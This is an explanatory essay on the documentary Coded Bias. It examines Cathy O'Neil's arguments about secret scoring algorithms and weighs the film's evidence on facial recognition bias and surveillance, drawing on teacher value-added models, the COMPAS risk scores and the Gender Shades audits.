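# Cathy O'Neil in the Documentary Coded Bias and the Facial Recognition Debate

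## The film and O'Neil's part in it

*Coded Bias* is an American documentary about the harm that automated decisions can do, and above all about facial recognition. Shalini Kantayya directed and produced it. The film follows Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, from a software failure in a graduate class to a hearing in the US Congress, and also visits London, Hong Kong, Brooklyn, Houston and Hangzhou, China. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil is its second main voice. She talks mostly about the scores that software gives teachers, borrowers, job applicants and defendants, and hardly at all about facial recognition.

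*Coded Bias* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in late January 2020, according to WHYY's *When bias is coded into our technology*, and competed in the US documentary section, as Kendall notes in *'Coded Bias' Exposes the Tech Made without Women and People of Color*. A small cinema release began on 11 November 2020, and a week later the film opened in "virtual cinemas", which sold online screenings during the pandemic. PBS, the American public broadcaster, showed it in March 2021 in its series Independent Lens, and Netflix added it on 5 April.

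### The white mask

Buolamwini came to the Media Lab in 2015. In her first semester she took a class called Science Fabrication, in which students read science fiction and try to build something impractical inspired by it. She chose to build the Aspire Mirror, which would lay another image, such as a lion or the tennis player Serena Williams, over the viewer's reflection and keep it in place as the viewer moved. She needed a camera on top of the mirror and software that could follow a face, but the software she found did not follow her face.

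Next, in a scene lasting a few seconds, Buolamwini puts on a white mask and the software detects a face. When she takes the mask off, the software no longer detects one. She gave a fuller account in 2025 on the interview podcast Design Matters. She had the mask for a Halloween party. Before reaching for it, she drew a face on her hand, and the software detected the drawing. It then detected the mask before she had it all the way on. She had also encountered the problem around 2011, as an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, when she programmed a robot to play peekaboo. It could not detect her face, so she tested it on a light-skinned roommate instead.

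In the film, Buolamwini first wonders about the lighting and the camera angle, then turns to the training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns patterns. To make software that finds faces, a programmer supplies many pictures of faces and many of other things, and the software learns to tell them apart. Buolamwini looked at such data sets and found that many contained mostly men and mostly lighter-skinned people, so systems were, as she puts it, less "familiar" with faces like hers.

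This is a plausible explanation, though the film offers less support for it than a viewer may think. Buolamwini never names the tracker on screen or says which pictures its makers used. The film shows one failure, gives a general fact about data sets, and leaves the viewer to assume the link between them. The drawing on her hand does make a simple lighting fault less likely, because the same software could detect it in the same office. Her later audits of commercial systems are much better evidence than the mask.

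### Three kinds of face technology

The mirror failed at face detection, which is determining whether an image contains a face. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each head before taking a picture. Facial analysis estimates a trait such as gender or age from a face, without identifying the person. An advertising screen in a shopping centre might use it to choose between an advert for men and one for women. Face identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out who the person is, as a photo app does when it labels a new photo with a friend's name. Police use live facial recognition when they run identification on passers-by through cameras, comparing their faces with a watchlist of people they are looking for.

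Buolamwini told Design Matters that she asks three separate questions: whether there is a face, what kind of face it is, and whose it is. The film covers all three, but nobody tells the viewer when the subject has changed. The white mask story is about detection, her tests of IBM and Microsoft concern software that guesses gender, and the London police vans and the entry system that a Brooklyn landlord wanted to install are about identification. In the clip of her testimony to Congress, she mentions the mask, the accuracy gaps and the errors of British police cameras within a few sentences of each other.

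The errors do different kinds of damage. If software cannot detect a woman's face, she cannot use it. A false match, in which a system wrongly reports that two images show the same person, can get the wrong person stopped and searched. Buolamwini did not say that one fault runs through all of these systems, though a viewer might leave with that impression.

### O'Neil before the film

O'Neil earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard and taught at Barnard College before she joined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. In the film she dates the job offer to 2006 and admits that she knew nothing about finance. After the crash she moved to RiskMetrics, a firm that measured financial risk. In an October 2016 talk at Harvard, recorded in the Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O'Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she said she had worked out a better way to measure the risk in credit default swaps (contracts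 that pay out if a borrower defaults) while at RiskMetrics, but nobody cared because it would have shown firms more risk than they wanted to admit. She left, started a blog called Mathbabe and joined the Occupy Wall Street protests.

She also took a job as a data scientist, predicting which visitors to the travel site Expedia would buy something so that the site could target its adverts. A venture capitalist visiting the office said he never wanted to see another advert for the University of Phoenix, a for-profit college, because those were not for people like him. O'Neil took this to mean that the industry was heading towards opportunities for some people and predatory offers for the rest, and she decided to write a book.

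Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. The title is her term for an algorithm that is secret, harmful, and either widespread or important. Her wording has shifted. A talk abstract from before publication, on the Belfer Center's page for *Weapons of Math Destruction*, uses "opaque" and "widespread" and emphasizes power. The page for her TED talk, *The era of blind faith in big data must end* (2017), uses "secret, important and harmful". In July 2026, on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil*, she named secrecy, the lack of anyone responsible for mistakes, and people's inability to opt out.

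None of these versions includes complexity. O'Neil judges a system by how it treats people, regardless of how it works inside. She said on the podcast that some of the worst systems are questionnaires with the points added up. This fits her definition of an algorithm in the film, which is simply the use of historical information to make a prediction about the future. It also explains how a mathematician who says little about cameras could appear in a film about them.

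The book also led O'Neil to found ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing) to check whether the algorithms that companies use are fair and legal. She dates the founding to October 2016, but TED's biography gives 2017.

### How the two women came together

Kantayya told Mjølkeråen (2020), in *HotDocs Interview*, that she discovered Buolamwini and O'Neil separately, through their TED talks. She also read O'Neil's book, according to an interview on the broadcaster's own site, Independent Lens' *"Coded Bias" Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The film's working title was "Racist Robots". Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that a film about facial recognition alone would have been easier to make, but she wanted to use facial recognition to introduce systems that are harder to see. The film therefore uses Buolamwini to present a failure that can be shown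 on camera and O'Neil to explain failures that can't.

Kantayya took time to settle the balance between O'Neil and Buolamwini. She told TNW, in *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), that she did not know she had a film until Buolamwini testified before Congress. She also told Independent Lens that she left out enough material for a series on health care, hiring and prison sentencing. Those subjects are closer to O'Neil's work than to Buolamwini's, so the editing probably cut O'Neil's side of the argument the most.

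O'Neil and Buolamwini had met years earlier. O'Neil spoke about her book in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 3 October 2016, according to Harvard Book Store's event listing, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Both women recall it on screen, but their accounts differ slightly. Buolamwini says that when she heard O'Neil, she realised she was not the only person noticing these problems. She does not mention her campaigning organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, at that point. Much later in the film, she explains the League by saying she had come to see the issue as larger than an art project, since such systems were governing people's lives.

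O'Neil gives a neater account of how the League began. In Washington to hear her friend Buolamwini testify, she recalls that they met on O'Neil's book tour and that, "according to her," Buolamwini decided that day to form the League. O'Neil is repeating what Buolamwini told her, and the film has no clip of Buolamwini saying it.

The dates are consistent with the talk having played a part. Georgia Tech's news record *The Algorithmic Justice League* (2016), which links to a post of that name about Buolamwini's work, is dated 23 December, less than twelve weeks after the talk. But Buolamwini has since said on Design Matters that the League began around the time of the November 2016 presidential election, after which colleagues at the Media Lab started to ask whether they should be working on something more useful. Both the talk and the election could have spurred her. Buolamwini says she found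 company that evening, but O'Neil should not be credited with the idea, since the white mask came about a year before the talk.

The film's editing blurs the order of events a little. Buolamwini describes her tests of company software before the bookstore scene, although she did not publish the results until 2018. The friendship lasted, and O'Neil wrote an endorsement for Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* (2023), which the bookseller Tertulia reproduces. According to the MIT Media Lab's page on the book, it tells how Buolamwini uncovered bias in commercial AI and founded the League.

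### O'Neil's scenes

The transcript that accompanies PBS's *Coded Bias* names no speakers, but O'Neil's talks and the reviews identify most of her lines. 4S's *Documentary Review*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science, credits her with the passage on online power, for instance, and The Film Stage with the proposal for a regulator. In order, she appears as follows:

1. At the bookstore she defines algorithms, objects that people take them for objective truth, and says that what worries her is who owns the code.
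2. In a passage on internet advertising she argues that data science automates an old habit of punishing the poor and elevating the rich.
3. She tells her own story, from a maths camp at 14 and a teacher who said that girls would never need maths to the hedge fund and her departure from it.
4. She visits a New York school where an old friend is principal and criticises the value-added model, which scores teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with predicted results. She returns after a Houston teacher has described what such a score did to him, to comment on the court ruling in that case.
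5. She describes the risk scores that judges see at sentencing as the algorithm that kept her up at night.
6. In Washington she calls for an "FDA for algorithms", a regulator that would demand evidence before a high-stakes system goes into use, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

In total, O'Neil speaks in six stretches of the film, which runs about 85 minutes. She may also have made the remark that China's social credit score amounts to "algorithmic obedience training", but PBS does not make clear who said it. Her clearest comment on surveillance cameras, in the passage on advertising, is almost dismissive. She says that people can get rid of street cameras because they are "viscerally horrible", but that the tracking that decides what a person deserves is subtler.

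O'Neil's phrases also appear in parts of the film where she does not. Buolamwini uses "weapons of math destruction" in her poem for the Brooklyn tenants, and the song over the closing credits repeats the question of who owns the code.

### Cases, clips and a talking machine

A blog review, *Dystopian non-fiction* (2021), calls Buolamwini the main protagonist and says she provides the storyline, "such as it is". The rest of the film is a series of individual cases. London police search a 14-year-old in school uniform after a false match, a woman on probation in Philadelphia learns that software has labelled her high-risk, and the Houston teacher Daniel Santos contrasts his awards with a bad score.

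Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that she had trouble finding people affected by algorithms because few of them knew that an algorithm was involved, so she relied on the research of the women in the film to trace them. Her difficulty supports O'Neil's point about secrecy. But because the film's cases come from the unusual people who found out, partly through the experts who appear beside them, viewers cannot judge from these cases how common algorithmic harm is.

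Kantayya intersperses the cases with clips from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Minority Report* and other science fiction. Early on, one of the experts says that Hollywood's thinking machines are "totally imaginary" and that real AI is just maths. The film nevertheless has an AI narrator, which opens it by greeting the world and saying how much it likes humans. These first lines come from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after 16 hours, by which time users had taught it to post racist and misogynistic abuse. About half of the narration comes from Tay's transcripts, according to TNW; an actor reads the rest from a script, and Kantayya modelled the character on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. By the middle of the film, the narrator describes itself as an invisible gatekeeper that decides who gets hired and fired.

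Kantayya defends the device by saying it connects Tay to systems that rest on "this same technology", but some of those systems work differently. Tay learned from what strangers typed to it, whereas the sentencing scores that trouble O'Neil most are sometimes calculated just by adding up answers on a form. The narrator also speaks as if the machine itself had power and wanted more, but in the bookstore scene O'Neil complains about the people who own the machine.

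## O'Neil's argument about secret scores and power

O'Neil never lays out her whole argument in one scene. Put together, her lines in the PBS transcript, most of them from the bookstore, make five claims:

1. Algorithms predict what people will do from what people did before, "using historical information to make a prediction about the future".
2. That history includes discrimination, so "the data embeds the past".
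3. Mathematics makes the result look neutral. Companies tout algorithms as "objective truth", and O'Neil came to see maths as "a shield for corrupt practices".
4. Power runs one way. "The people who own the code then deploy it on other people", who have no code to use in return.
5. People with a bad score do not learn the reason and cannot contest it, because "there is no appeal system".

The claims about history and false neutrality are reasons to suspect that many scores are wrong or unjust. The complaint about power would apply even to a perfectly accurate score. Suppose a lender could predict without error who will repay a loan. A woman it turned down still wouldn't know why or what she could change, and the lender would still know far more about her than she knew about it.

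In O'Neil's example of online advertising, more accurate targeting does more harm. She says data scientists compete mostly for the attention of rich people, while "predatory industries" such as payday lenders, for-profit colleges and the casino Caesars Palace compete for the attention of the poor. A payday lender wants to reach people who are short of money this week, and the better its model finds them, the more it earns. In 2026, on SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, O'Neil said she had once analysed a payday lender's data for the attorney general of Illinois, where the legal ceiling on interest was about 36% a year. With a compulsory insurance product added, the loans cost more than 500%. The film has no figures on who sees which adverts, so this part of her argument describes how the targeting works but not how common it is.

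### How a teacher's score is made

The value-added model is a better test of O'Neil's argument, because New York City released its teachers' scores and outsiders could check them. Corcoran (2010), in *Can Teachers be Evaluated by their Students' Test Scores?*, explains the calculation with an invented pupil, Melissa, who has a learning disability and a low family income. She scored 35 in maths last year, and the district predicts from the records of similar pupils that she will score 39 this year. She scores 42, so her teacher gets credit for three points. The average of these differences across the class is the teacher's value-added, which New York turned into a percentile rank among teachers of the same grade and subject with similar experience.

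Anything the prediction leaves out counts for or against the teacher. Corcoran mentions a disruptive classmate, an illness going round the class and a dog barking on the day of the test. These effects average out over many years but may not in a single year, and WNYC's *City Teacher Data Reports Are Released* noted that the city had judged some teachers on as few as 10 pupils.

O'Neil's main evidence comes from Gary Rubinstein, a teacher and blogger. Based on his analysis, she calls the model "almost a random number generator" in her TED talk, which Naked Capitalism's *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil* (2017) transcribes. Rubinstein (2012), in *Gary Rubinstein's Analysis of NYC Value-Added Data, Part 1 and 2*, found 665 teachers who had two scores for 2010 because they had taught the same subject to two different grades. The two scores should have been close if the model measured teaching skill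 well, but the correlation between them was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. One teacher scored 97 for sixth-grade maths and 6 for seventh-grade maths.

The table compares Rubinstein's results with those expected from a real random number generator picking pairs of numbers between 0 and 100.

| Gap between the two scores | Rubinstein's 665 teachers | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|
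| Average | nearly 30 points | 33 points |
| 40 points or more | 28% | 36% |
| 60 points or more | 10% | 16% |
| 70 points or more | 5% | 9% |

So "almost" random is a fair description for these teachers. O'Neil is more careful in the film, where she calls the model "better than random but just a little bit".

Some of Rubinstein's evidence is weaker. He also found that only 52% of new teachers improved their score in their second year, and took this as proof that the scores had failed, since nearly every teacher gets better after the first year. But as one reader pointed out under his post, New York ranked first-year and second-year teachers separately, so about half would go up and half down even if all of them had improved.

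Di Carlo defends the method. One-year scores from small samples are bound to be unstable, Di Carlo argues, and the fault lies with officials who attach consequences to them without requiring enough pupils or allowing for error. More data does reduce the error. Corcoran calculated that the margin of error around a New York maths teacher's rank spanned 61 percentile points on average with one year of results, and 34 with up to three years. Even with the extra years, the margins were so wide that half of the maths teachers had ranges that overlapped with those of at least 60% of their colleagues.

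The scores did contain some information. Of the Houston reading teachers in the bottom fifth one year, 36% were there again the next, compared with the 20% expected by chance, but 23% rose to the top two fifths. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2012), in *value added assessment political fail*, criticises the scores of individual teachers but not the research on how much teachers differ as a group, which is much easier to estimate. A score can therefore be good enough for research but far too weak to justify firing a teacher.

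### Daniel Santos and the Houston ruling

Houston used the scores to push teachers out. In the film, Daniel Santos says that he had been Teacher of the Year twice and had a file of excellent evaluations when the algorithm classified him as a bad teacher. His record conflicted with the score, and he had no way to find out why. This doesn't prove the score was wrong, since his managers could have overrated him.

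Santos, several colleagues and their union sued the school district in 2014. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) sets out the facts. The district bought its scores from a software company, SAS, which kept the code secret from both the teachers and the district. Nobody at the district checked the results. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher would get. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of everyone, which could change every other teacher's score. The district's goal was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

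This closely matches O'Neil's complaint about appeals, but her question about who owns the code fits less well. SAS owned the code, but the district had the power to fire people, and it relied on numbers it couldn't check. The people in charge knew little more about the model than the teachers did. O'Neil found the same thing in New York, where she learned that nobody in the city had access to the formula.

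On screen, O'Neil says a judge found that the teachers' "due process rights had been violated" when they were fired for reasons no one could understand. That overstates the ruling. The district had asked for summary judgment, which means deciding the claims in its favour without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith agreed on every claim except procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to contest a decision. He wrote that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and that due process required an opportunity to test them. O'Neil's summary is understandable given that language, but the ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, and the district settled before any trial. The teachers also didn't have to show that anyone had been fired, because they wanted an order to stop the practice and a realistic threat to their jobs was enough.

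The claims that failed are just as relevant to O'Neil's argument. The teachers argued that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even ones with marginal results. The teachers' own expert had also conceded that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith was receptive to the complaint about secrecy but rejected the complaint that the scores were nearly random.

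The teachers' union AFT reports in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to fire teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 towards legal costs. The agreement allowed a model that teachers could check, but the local union's president said the district had no contractor willing or able to provide one.

### Why the ruling did not spread

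O'Neil asks in the film why the decision "doesn't spread to all kinds of algorithms". The main reason is that the Fourteenth Amendment, on which the teachers relied, restrains states and their agencies, so it binds a public school district but not a bank, a private employer or an advertising platform. It also requires that a person's life, liberty or property be at stake. Houston's teachers had contracts, which the law treats as property, but people who have only applied for a job have no property right in it. A pre-trial ruling from one federal trial court also does not bind other courts.

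People challenging private companies have to rely on ordinary statutes, and credit is one of the areas where these are strongest. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If a credit report played a part, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score it used, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report. O'Neil's claim that there is "no appeal system" is therefore too sweeping for applicants whom a lender has refused.

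Her example, though, is people who never got a credit card offer, and she is right about them. Lenders have to give reasons for a refusal only if someone has applied. They can choose whom to invite from credit agencies' records, and someone they leave out has no refusal to question. The law lets people remove their names from these lists, but that does not help someone who wanted an offer. Online advertising has the same gap, because people cannot know about an advert they were never shown.

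### Risk scores and two kinds of fairness

Courts and probation offices are part of the state, so the Houston argument should have a better chance there. The film briefly covers three tools: a new sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, the software that the news organisation ProPublica investigated, and the system used by Philadelphia's probation department.

The woman on probation in Philadelphia had been home for four years, had a job and had received citations from the mayor and the City Council. Her probation officer still told her to report every week, and said there was "no way" to set anything positive against the algorithm's result. In the same scene, someone points out that weekly reporting could have made her lose the job, which could then have made her high-risk. This makes such a score very hard to check, because a label that helps cause what it predicts will look accurate in the records.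 But the film includes only her side, and no information about what went into the score.

O'Neil objects that the questions behind risk scores are "proxies for race and class". The film backs this up with ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

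The film leaves out the reply from the developer, Northpointe. The company argued that a given label meant much the same thing for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' numbers were right, but they measured different kinds of fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, soon proved that a score generally can't satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

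A small invented example shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Reoffenders whom the tool labels | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool labels | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The "high-risk" label is right 60% of the time in both groups, and the tool catches 60% of reoffenders in both, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the label as one in group B. Suppose the developer fixes this by reducing the number of people wrongly labelled in group A from 20 to 5, or 10% of the harmless people in that group, while still catching the same 30 reoffenders. The label is then right for 30 of the 35 people who get it in group A, or 86%, but still for only 60% in group B.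 A judge would have to interpret "high-risk" differently for each group. The label could be equally reliable in both groups, with equal error rates, only if the tool predicted perfectly or the groups reoffended at the same rate.

The proof weakens the simple charge that COMPAS was biased, because any imperfect tool would fail one of the two tests. It also supports O'Neil's argument. If no formula can pass both tests, somebody has to make a moral choice about which error matters more. She calls algorithms "opinions embedded in code", and here the opinion belonged to a company whose formula defendants could not inspect. The records also count arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in "reoffending" comes from the police.

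Courts have so far not agreed with her that the practice is unlawful. A footnote in the Houston opinion cites *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court held in 2016 that a judge could use a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. O'Neil told SuperDataScience in 2026 that she still thinks such scores are unconstitutional.

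### Human judges and the Apple Card

One objection to this argument is that people are biased and opaque too. A judge can't fully explain a hunch, and a manager may not admit to a prejudice. O'Neil concedes in the film that people made these decisions before algorithms did, and that "humans can be unfair". But she worries that a supposedly neutral algorithm lets everyone "stop thinking about that".

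When a listener put the objection to her in 2026, O'Neil called it a fair question and said that an institution should run an algorithm alongside people before replacing them with it. This is a good answer, although it gives up any claim that algorithms are always worse. Her example was weaker. She said that officials never compared the value-added model with their earlier ways of evaluating teachers, but New York did make a comparison of this kind. In an experiment that Corcoran describes, the city gave value-added reports to 140 randomly chosen principals and not to another 140. Teachers with higher scores tended to have better ratings from principals who had not yet seen the scores. The two methods agreed to some extent, which is hard to explain if the model was purely a random number generator.

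The film's clip about the Apple Card shows how secrecy can also mislead people into suspecting discrimination. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that he had received ten times his wife's credit limit although they had no separate accounts or assets, and a tech entrepreneur called the algorithm sexist. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021, the month PBS showed the film, the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. It found that applicants with similar credit histories had generally received similar terms, and that spouses who shared their money could still have very different histories. But it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

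The clip is therefore not an example of proven sexism, but the finding doesn't refute O'Neil. Settling the question took everyone's data, which the regulator had and a couple comparing two credit limits did not. O'Neil herself said in 2026 that it is very hard to prove that a biased system harmed one particular person, and much easier to detect the bias across a whole group. By that reasoning, the right the Houston teachers wanted, to check one's own score, would not be enough to expose discrimination.

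### What O'Neil says now

O'Neil's July 2026 list of secrecy, unaccountability and the lack of an opt-out emphasizes compulsion more than her lines in the film do, although "opt out" was the host's phrase and her own words were "They don't have choices." The point about compulsion applies well to the teachers and the woman on probation. It applies less well to her newest example, chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, which she now ranks among the most terrifying algorithms. Nobody has to use a chatbot the way Santos had to accept a score. Her complaint about accountability covers that case better.

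O'Neil said that the older systems in her book are "still awful" and that nobody has addressed them. This is too pessimistic about Houston, where the settlement stopped the firing of teachers over scores they could not check. She did see progress in Illinois and Connecticut, which have passed laws that take effect in 2027 and, by her account, require audits of some AI systems. She puts more hope in lawsuits. She pointed to a recent case in which social media companies had to pay over a girl's anxiety and depression, and said that lobbyists had not influenced the jury.

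She has also noticed a change in who gets watched. When she was researching the book, truckers and teachers told her that algorithms happened to them, while people she met at TED in 2017 thought the technology was happening for them. Now that companies such as Meta plan to record their own employees' keystrokes, she expects more white-collar workers to share the truckers' view.

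## The film's case against facial recognition

*Coded Bias* makes two arguments against facial recognition. The first is that the technology makes more mistakes with some people than with others, above all with dark-skinned women. The second is that it would threaten people's freedom even if it never made a mistake. Buolamwini provides most of the evidence on accuracy. The argument about freedom comes mainly from Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that the film follows around London, and from tenants in Brooklyn. Buolamwini makes this argument too, saying, "Even if I'm perfectly classified, that just enables surveillance."

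A company can respond to complaints about accuracy by training its software on more varied faces, but this doesn't address the liberty argument. It may even strengthen that argument, because software that recognises everybody makes it easier to track any individual. Campaigners who rely on error rates may also have little left to argue once those rates fall.

### Gender Shades

The film's evidence on accuracy starts with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial software that labels faces as male or female. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

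Existing collections of test photos contained few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government set. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They ran the test in April and May 2017.

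In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a student at the University of Toronto, repeated the test and added Amazon's product, Rekognition. The table gives the percentage of faces each product mislabelled.

| Product | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
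| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |

The 2017 products had an overall accuracy of about 88% to 94%, so a buyer who saw only the average would have missed the problem. Amazon's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2018.

The gap appeared even among the South African members alone, whose photos were consistent and of high resolution. In that group, Microsoft's product labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Photo quality could still have caused some of the gap in the full set, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones.

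The audit is weaker evidence about the cause of the errors. Buolamwini blames skewed training data, as she does for the mirror, but none of the three companies had disclosed its training data. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so skin colour alone can't explain its errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

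The rapid improvement shows that dark skin was not an insurmountable technical obstacle. In the film, Buolamwini makes this point about IBM, saying that "the laws of physics did not change". The 2018 scores may somewhat overstate the software's accuracy, because the original paper contained enough detail for the companies to rebuild the test and tune their software to it.

### Amazon's objection

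Amazon was selling Rekognition to police forces, so it had the most to lose. Matt Wood, a manager at its cloud-computing arm AWS, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that the audit tested facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, which matches one face with others and relies on different technology and training data. He also said the researchers had used an outdated version. Amazon tested the newer one on 12,000 photos of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how well it labelled gender. In a separate matching test, Rekognition made no false matches at the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommends to police. The confidence score is the software's own estimate of how reliable a result is.

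In the film, Buolamwini says that Wood's distinction "doesn't even make sense" and was not an informed critique. She is too dismissive, because a system can be bad at guessing gender and good at matching faces, and the error rates in *Gender Shades* don't measure how often police software picks the wrong person. ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that virtually all the news coverage had confused the two tasks.

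Buolamwini's written reply to Amazon was better. She argued that some customers keep running old versions, that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The article also quotes an Oregon sheriff's office, one of the few known police users of Rekognition: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Amazon's perfect score therefore came from a setting that its own customer did not use. Amazon had also sorted its photos by ethnicity, which could hide errors that mostly affect the darkest-skinned people in a group.

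A group of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit in April 2019. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), they wrote that bias in one kind of system was "cause for concern" in the other. That is a good reason to test face matching for bias, but it doesn't show that face matching is biased.

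In December 2019, a month before the film's premiere, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published test results for 189 algorithms and 18 million photos. NIST found that false-positive rates differed between groups much more than false-negative rates did, and that they differed in many but not all algorithms. In some one-to-one tests, software falsely matched African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. So Buolamwini's suspicion about face matching was right for many products, although her own audits had not shown it.

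### What "98% wrong" means

In the film, Big Brother Watch says its freedom of information requests showed that 98% of live facial recognition matches in London wrongly identified an innocent person as a wanted one. The figure was based on only 104 alerts, two of them correct, from the Metropolitan Police's early trials. In her written testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) cites a similar figure of 91% for South Wales Police, whose system misidentified more than 2,400 people. In the film's clip of the hearing, she gives the 2,400 figure without naming the force, so viewers may assume it refers to London.

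It is easy to hear "98% wrong" as meaning that the cameras misjudge 98 of every 100 faces. They don't. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 2 of them are wanted. The system flags 90% of wanted people and 1% of everyone else:

- It flags 90% of the 2 wanted people, or 1.8 on average.
- It flags 1% of the 9,998 others, or about 100.
- Of roughly 102 alerts, about 100 are false, or 98%.

Yet 99% of innocent people walk past without an alert. The false alerts outnumber the true ones because almost nobody in the crowd is wanted. If 200 of the 10,000 were wanted, the same software would produce 180 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only 35% of its alerts would be wrong.

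The 98% figure is still relevant to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, because it shows that an alert in those trials was almost worthless as grounds for suspicion. It is unsuitable for comparing software, since it depends heavily on who is in the crowd. It also doesn't measure differences by race or sex, so it doesn't support the claim of bias that follows it in the film.

### Street stops and a front door

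The film shows two police stops in London, and only one involves an error. In that stop, four plainclothes officers took a 14-year-old boy in school uniform into a side street, then searched and fingerprinted him. After 10 or 15 minutes they told him he was not the person they wanted, a mistake that better software might have prevented.

It would not have helped the other person, a man who saw the campaigners' placards, pulled up his jacket to cover his face and walked past the van. The police followed him, demanded his identity and fined him, though no computer had matched him to anyone. An officer explains on camera that covering his face gave the police grounds to stop him. This is the film's best evidence for the liberty argument, because it shows the police treating an attempt to avoid the scan as suspicious in itself.

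Big Brother Watch also compares faces with fingerprints and DNA. A campaigner says British police need specific legal powers to take those, but can in effect take anyone's "biometric photo" and keep it. This criticism applies more to police photo collections than to the vans, because the Metropolitan Police says the vans immediately delete the data of people who don't match. The watchlist is a more serious worry. Jenny Jones, a member of the House of Lords who joined the group's legal challenge, says she was once on a police list of "domestic extremists" while she was a politician whose job included holding the police to account. If police used a list like that, perfectly accurate software would only make the abuse more efficient.

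The film gives little time to the benefits of facial recognition. While Buolamwini prepares for her testimony, an adviser warns her that someone will probably mention a gunman in Annapolis whom police had recently identified with the technology. The adviser suggests making the harm to people vivid for the committee. That may be good advice for a witness, but viewers need to hear about both the benefits and the harms to judge the technology.

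The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised complex in Brownsville, Brooklyn, wanted to install a face-scanning entry system. The complex already had surveillance cameras. One tenant shows Buolamwini the kind of photo that management sends to people it suspects of wrongdoing, with the person circled and the apartment number written on it. Another asks why the landlord didn't start with his building in Lower Manhattan, where she says tenants pay about $5,000 a month.

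Buolamwini makes both arguments in her testimony for these tenants, 134 of whom formally opposed the plan. On accuracy, over 90% of the residents were people of colour, many were women, and some were children or elderly, but the landlord had not asked the supplier, StoneLock, how well the system worked for such groups. StoneLock cited its customers among the largest American companies, but office staff are not a good test population for a building with children in it. An error at the front door could also lock someone out of their home. On liberty, she writes that nobody should have to hand over face data to have a home. A lower error rate would not satisfy the tenant who says "I feel that I as a human being should not be tracked".

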